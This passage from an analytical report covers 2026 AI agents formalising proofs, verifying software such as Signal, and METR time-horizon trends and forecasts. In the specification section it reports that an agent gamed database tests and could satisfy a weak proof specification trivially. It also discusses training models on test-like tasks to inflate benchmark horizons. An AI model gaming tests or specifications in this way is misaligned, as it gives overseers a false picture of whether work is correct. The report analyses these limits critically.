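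The agents' first attempts failed even though they had the same checker, because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, explains that people and agents can work on different theorems in parallel. Once an agent has stated a theorem precisely, others can use it before anyone has proved it, and any valid proof will do. Parts of a program are seldom so independent, because other parts may rely on their speed, memory use or undocumented behavior.

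The longest example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems with the published record and many minor errors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a flaw in one published argument and proved the result another way. Evidently people had also left mistakes in very long proofs, despite decades of study.

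These projects show that agents can carry out a very large number of dependent steps without leaving an error in the result. However, both started from published proofs, much as the voting experiment started from a strategy. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says people learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

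### Verified software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzz testing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), so they had already undergone a good deal of automatic testing.

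In November, Google DeepMind applied the same approach to Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had agents prove that Signal's existing code provides several protections. One of them, forward secrecy, keeps old messages private even if somebody later steals a key. The proofs cover a small program built from Signal's code for conversations between two people, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

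Published line counts differ for both projects. Smith gives 180 million lines for the Anthropic proofs, while Keles (2026) mentions a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Chaudhuri and colleagues give about 6.5 million lines for Signal, but the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". These counts don't measure how much of a program's behaviour the proofs cover.

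The results of both projects suggest that proof is becoming practical as a check on code from any source. They don't show how often agents write correct programs, because the agents wrote proofs about programs that already existed. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), an early prototype developed with Microsoft Research, uses proof to check code that agents write. People review a plan of what the software should do, and a tool called Verus checks a proof that the agent's code meets the plan. Tests cover whatever cannot be proved.

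### Stating the right specification

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing a file always recovers the original. A compression program needs this property, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also have it and would save no space. An agent that needed only to satisfy this specification could game it just as the other agent gamed the database tests.

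A proof may also describe something other than the software people run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of an existing program, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but a proof about a model does not apply to the real program wherever the two differ. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided part of this problem by proving properties of the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs.

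The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that the checker accepts without proof, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. People have far less to review, because there is only about one such line for every 250 lines of proof. But at the error rates Panko cites for tested code, 26,000 lines would contain between 26 and 78 errors. Careful review may leave fewer. Many of these errors would only make a proof fail, but a few could make a proof succeed when the real program is insecure.

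Proof therefore helps more when the specification can be short. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used an automatic comparison to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The specification for a payroll program has to include every tax band and exemption, so it may be almost as long as the program. If the specification's author has misread a tax rule, an agent can prove that the program follows the specification and employees will still receive the wrong pay.

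## Repeated measurement: what has changed from one model generation to the next

When researchers give successive models the same tasks, the curve of success rate against task length can move towards longer tasks with the same slope, or it can become flatter or steeper. The difference matters to anyone who needs software that works nearly every time.

### Moving the curve and changing its slope

The table shows a hypothetical family of models whose curve shifts without changing slope. It uses METR's logistic formula with β = 0.86, the value at which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The three 50% horizons are close to METR's figures for leading models in early 2025, late 2025 and late 2026.

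| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 5 hours 20 minutes | 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 81% | 94% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 14% | 41% | 74% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 4% | 15% | 42% |
| 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 17 seconds | 92 seconds | 8 minutes |

Models become more reliable on tasks of every length. The drop in reliability between one-hour and eight-hour tasks also shrinks, from 36 percentage points to 20, so the curve would look flatter on a benchmark with no tasks longer than eight hours, even though β has not changed.

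The 99% horizon, however, remains about 1/210 of the 50% horizon. The newest of these models can do a day's work three times out of four, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

A flatter curve would raise success rates on very long tasks and lower them on short ones. If β fell to 0.6 and the 50% horizon stayed at 27 hours, success on 200-hour tasks would rise from 15% to 23%. Success on one-hour tasks would drop from 94% to 88%, and the 99% horizon would shrink from eight minutes to 46 seconds. The 99% horizon would move closer to the 50% horizon only if the curve became steeper. With a β of 2 and the same 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be 2.7 hours.

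### The growth of time horizons

In early 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (confidence interval 32 to 106 minutes), 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes (170 to 729). The intervals for the two Claude models do not overlap, so the improvement between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

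Horizons have also grown faster over time. METR found that they doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days among models released since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days among those released since 2024 (about 17-fold). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

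Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would mean doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the rate METR reports. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks alone can change the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The larger set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software it runs the agents in, which made little difference.

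The newest models have the least certain time horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. It warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models failed fewer of its tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Human completion times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set and used estimates for the rest.

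The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A consistent error multiplies every model's horizon by about the same factor, so it barely changes the growth rate. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical programmer, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

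Training a model on the kinds of task used in the test could inflate its measured time horizon. *how to game the metr plot* notes that METR had only six tasks of two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly hacking contests, and that the model failed them all, so training on such contests could have lengthened a later model's horizon considerably. The trend across the whole series is less vulnerable to this, because it includes models from several companies and the task set was enlarged twice.

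Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models. Some of the growth in time horizon after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, therefore required little improvement in the models. This does not explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

### Later results on whole programs

Improvement on complete products has been at least as fast. Catasta reports that the share of fully working builds in ViBench 2.0 rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. The figures cover the eight products that Replit has made public. Replit released these products with the results, so the models had probably not trained on the tasks, although their training data would have covered the popular software that the products imitate.

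Strict scoring makes the rise look more abrupt than the underlying improvement. If a product's 32 or so test plans were independent, raising each plan's chance of success from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of a fully correct build from 3% to 53%, while the failure rate per plan would fall about fivefold. Under the same assumption, the size of product that models get completely right half the time would grow from about six test plans to 35. These gains are large, but the benchmark does not compare small products with large ones, so it gives no direct evidence of how steeply errors rise with product size.

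No open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) delivered a fully working product in Catasta's tests, so the improvement has not yet reached all the models that people use.

Scores on ProgramBench have also risen. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of about 51% of the tests in May 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 79.5% in the trial by Lyu and colleagues. That trial used only 30 of the 200 programs and a different harness, which may account for part of the gain. Not every new model did better, as GPT-6 Sol scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on Vetto's version are not directly comparable with the original scores, because it has different programs and fairer tests.

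Old and new results on MirrorCode are harder to compare because Epoch AI has changed the test conditions. The original study covered all 25 programs and gave most attempts a budget of one billion tokens. The current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, allows ten billion tokens and uses two programming languages instead of up to six. Leaving out the small programs would lower a model's score, while the larger budget would probably raise it. To measure progress, Epoch AI would have to rerun older models under the new conditions.

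### Whether the slope has changed

If the curve moves without changing slope, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by the same factor for tasks of every length. We can therefore use the improvement on short tasks to predict the improvement on long ones, then check whether the real improvement was larger.

On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 73% of the shortest tasks and 14% of those of one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 completed 98% and 90%. Its odds of success on the shortest tasks were about 18 times those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same increase on the longer tasks would have raised the success rate from 14% to 75%. An equal improvement in odds on short and long tasks therefore explains most of the narrowing of the gap between them. The other 15 percentage points of Claude Opus 5's 90% amount to about six of the 42 longer tasks, and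 could easily come from memorized published fixes.

OpenAI has published a similar series on its own researchers' work, which agents are much less likely to have memorised. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks without human help. The last row is our prediction for October if the slope had not changed since March.

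| | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% |
| October, if the curve had only moved | 46% | 30% |

Again, the longer tasks improved a little more than a shift of the curve alone would predict. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a β of 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, but the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. If these curves are right, agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones.

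The change in the 80% horizon is much less certain than the change in the 50% horizon, because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as any in the data. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. The tasks also differed between the two months, since researchers chose what to give the agents. Task lengths and success rates are both estimates.

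METR's own figures are similarly ambiguous. Fitting a separate slope to each model suggests a flatter curve for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a single shared slope predicts missing results better. All three series show that the curve has moved a long way in less than two years. They give only weak evidence that it has become slightly flatter, and none shows the steepening that would bring the 99% horizon closer to the 50% one.

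### The objection to a 50% threshold

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects to METR's choice of 50% success as its main threshold. Few people would rely on software that works half the time, and a 99% threshold would give much shorter time horizons.

METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same.

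Both positions can be right, because the reliability threshold can affect when models reach a given task length without affecting how fast that length grows. In the imaginary family of models above, the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about eight months after reaching 50%, and 99% reliability about 28 months after reaching 50%.

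This reply depends on the curve keeping its shape up to 99%, which nobody has measured. If an agent misread 2% of all requests, however short, it could never reach 99% just by getting better at long tasks. The OpenAI figures are another reason for caution, since they suggest that the 80% horizon may have grown much more slowly than the 50% one. The two horizons are also not fully independent evidence, because METR reads both from the same fitted curve.

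An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful if its work is easy to check, because someone can discard the failures and try again. Retrying has limited benefit, though, because attempts at the same task mostly succeed or fail together.

By contrast, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that fixed success thresholds make METR's charts understate progress towards human performance. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so requiring the same success rate at every length holds models to a standard that people don't meet.

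### Why the gains might slow

Companies train models to program partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Tests make code easy to score. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it may have sped up less on work whose correctness is hard to verify.

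A good deal of software work is hard to score. A program can pass its tests on the day an agent finishes it, but developers learn whether its design is easy to change only as they change it over the next year. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so difficulty in scoring seems to slow progress but not stop it.

The type of work can affect success more than its length does. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. In the same data, doubling the length of a task lowered success by only 11 percentage points in October.

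Naam thinks the gap between performance on tests and on real work is growing. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

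Naam discusses one reply, that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of requests lacked essential information and an agent could not complete them, it would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon is therefore a strict standard for messy work. We calculate from OpenAI's figures that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast.

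Training on long tasks may also become harder. A model that works for a week and then receives a single pass or fail gets very little information for the computing it used. Vetto notes that whole-program tasks partly avoid this problem, because hundreds of automatic checks can give credit for partial progress. More generally, the recent speed-up may have come partly from companies devoting a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning. That share cannot keep rising for long, and afterwards growth would depend more on the total amount of computing and on better methods.

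Better methods may come faster because AI now helps with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

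### What long tasks cost

The cost of a given piece of work has been falling, as the ViBench builds show, but spending on the hardest work has been rising. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Epoch AI also increased the basic MirrorCode budget tenfold.

Agents can cost more per task and still be economical, because the tasks are also getting longer. Rebuilding gotree with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $251, or between about 40 cents and three dollars for each hour that Epoch AI estimates an engineer would need. At the same rate, a task ten times as long would cost about $2,500, still far less than an engineer would.

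Cost would become a limit if it grew much faster than the length of the task. The long runs described earlier give some reason to expect this, since agents sometimes worked for hours without improving their scores. A company that saves ten weeks of programming may also still have to pay people to check the result, and cheaper models do not reduce that cost unless they can do the checking too.

### Forecasts

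Extending METR's trend shows roughly how much the assumptions matter. The table gives estimates of when models could complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. The estimates start from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and assume a constant growth rate and an unchanged slope (β = 0.86).

| Required success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
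| 50% | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | May 2028 | July 2029 |
| 99% | December 2029 | June 2032 |

These dates apply only to tidy tasks like METR's. If horizons on a company's real work were 33 times shorter, as in one of Naam's comparisons, but grew at the same rate, every date in the middle column would be about 18 months later. If they grew more slowly, the delay would keep increasing.

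Past results cannot establish which growth rate to use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's results and found that all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours.

Some forecasters expect progress to accelerate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They moved their forecast earlier mainly because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR considers that estimate uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, much of the reason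 for the earlier date disappears.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a slightly later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and announces that the company already has an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's October figures, however, agents working without human help completed only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours, so a system can be a valuable assistant on long projects well before it can be left to finish them.

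*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* predicted that models would match people on METR's kind of software task in early 2026, or in late 2026 if people with better incentives did better on the longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The later date therefore looks about right for tidy tasks done by one person, but the result does not extend to the large systems that teams build and maintain over years.
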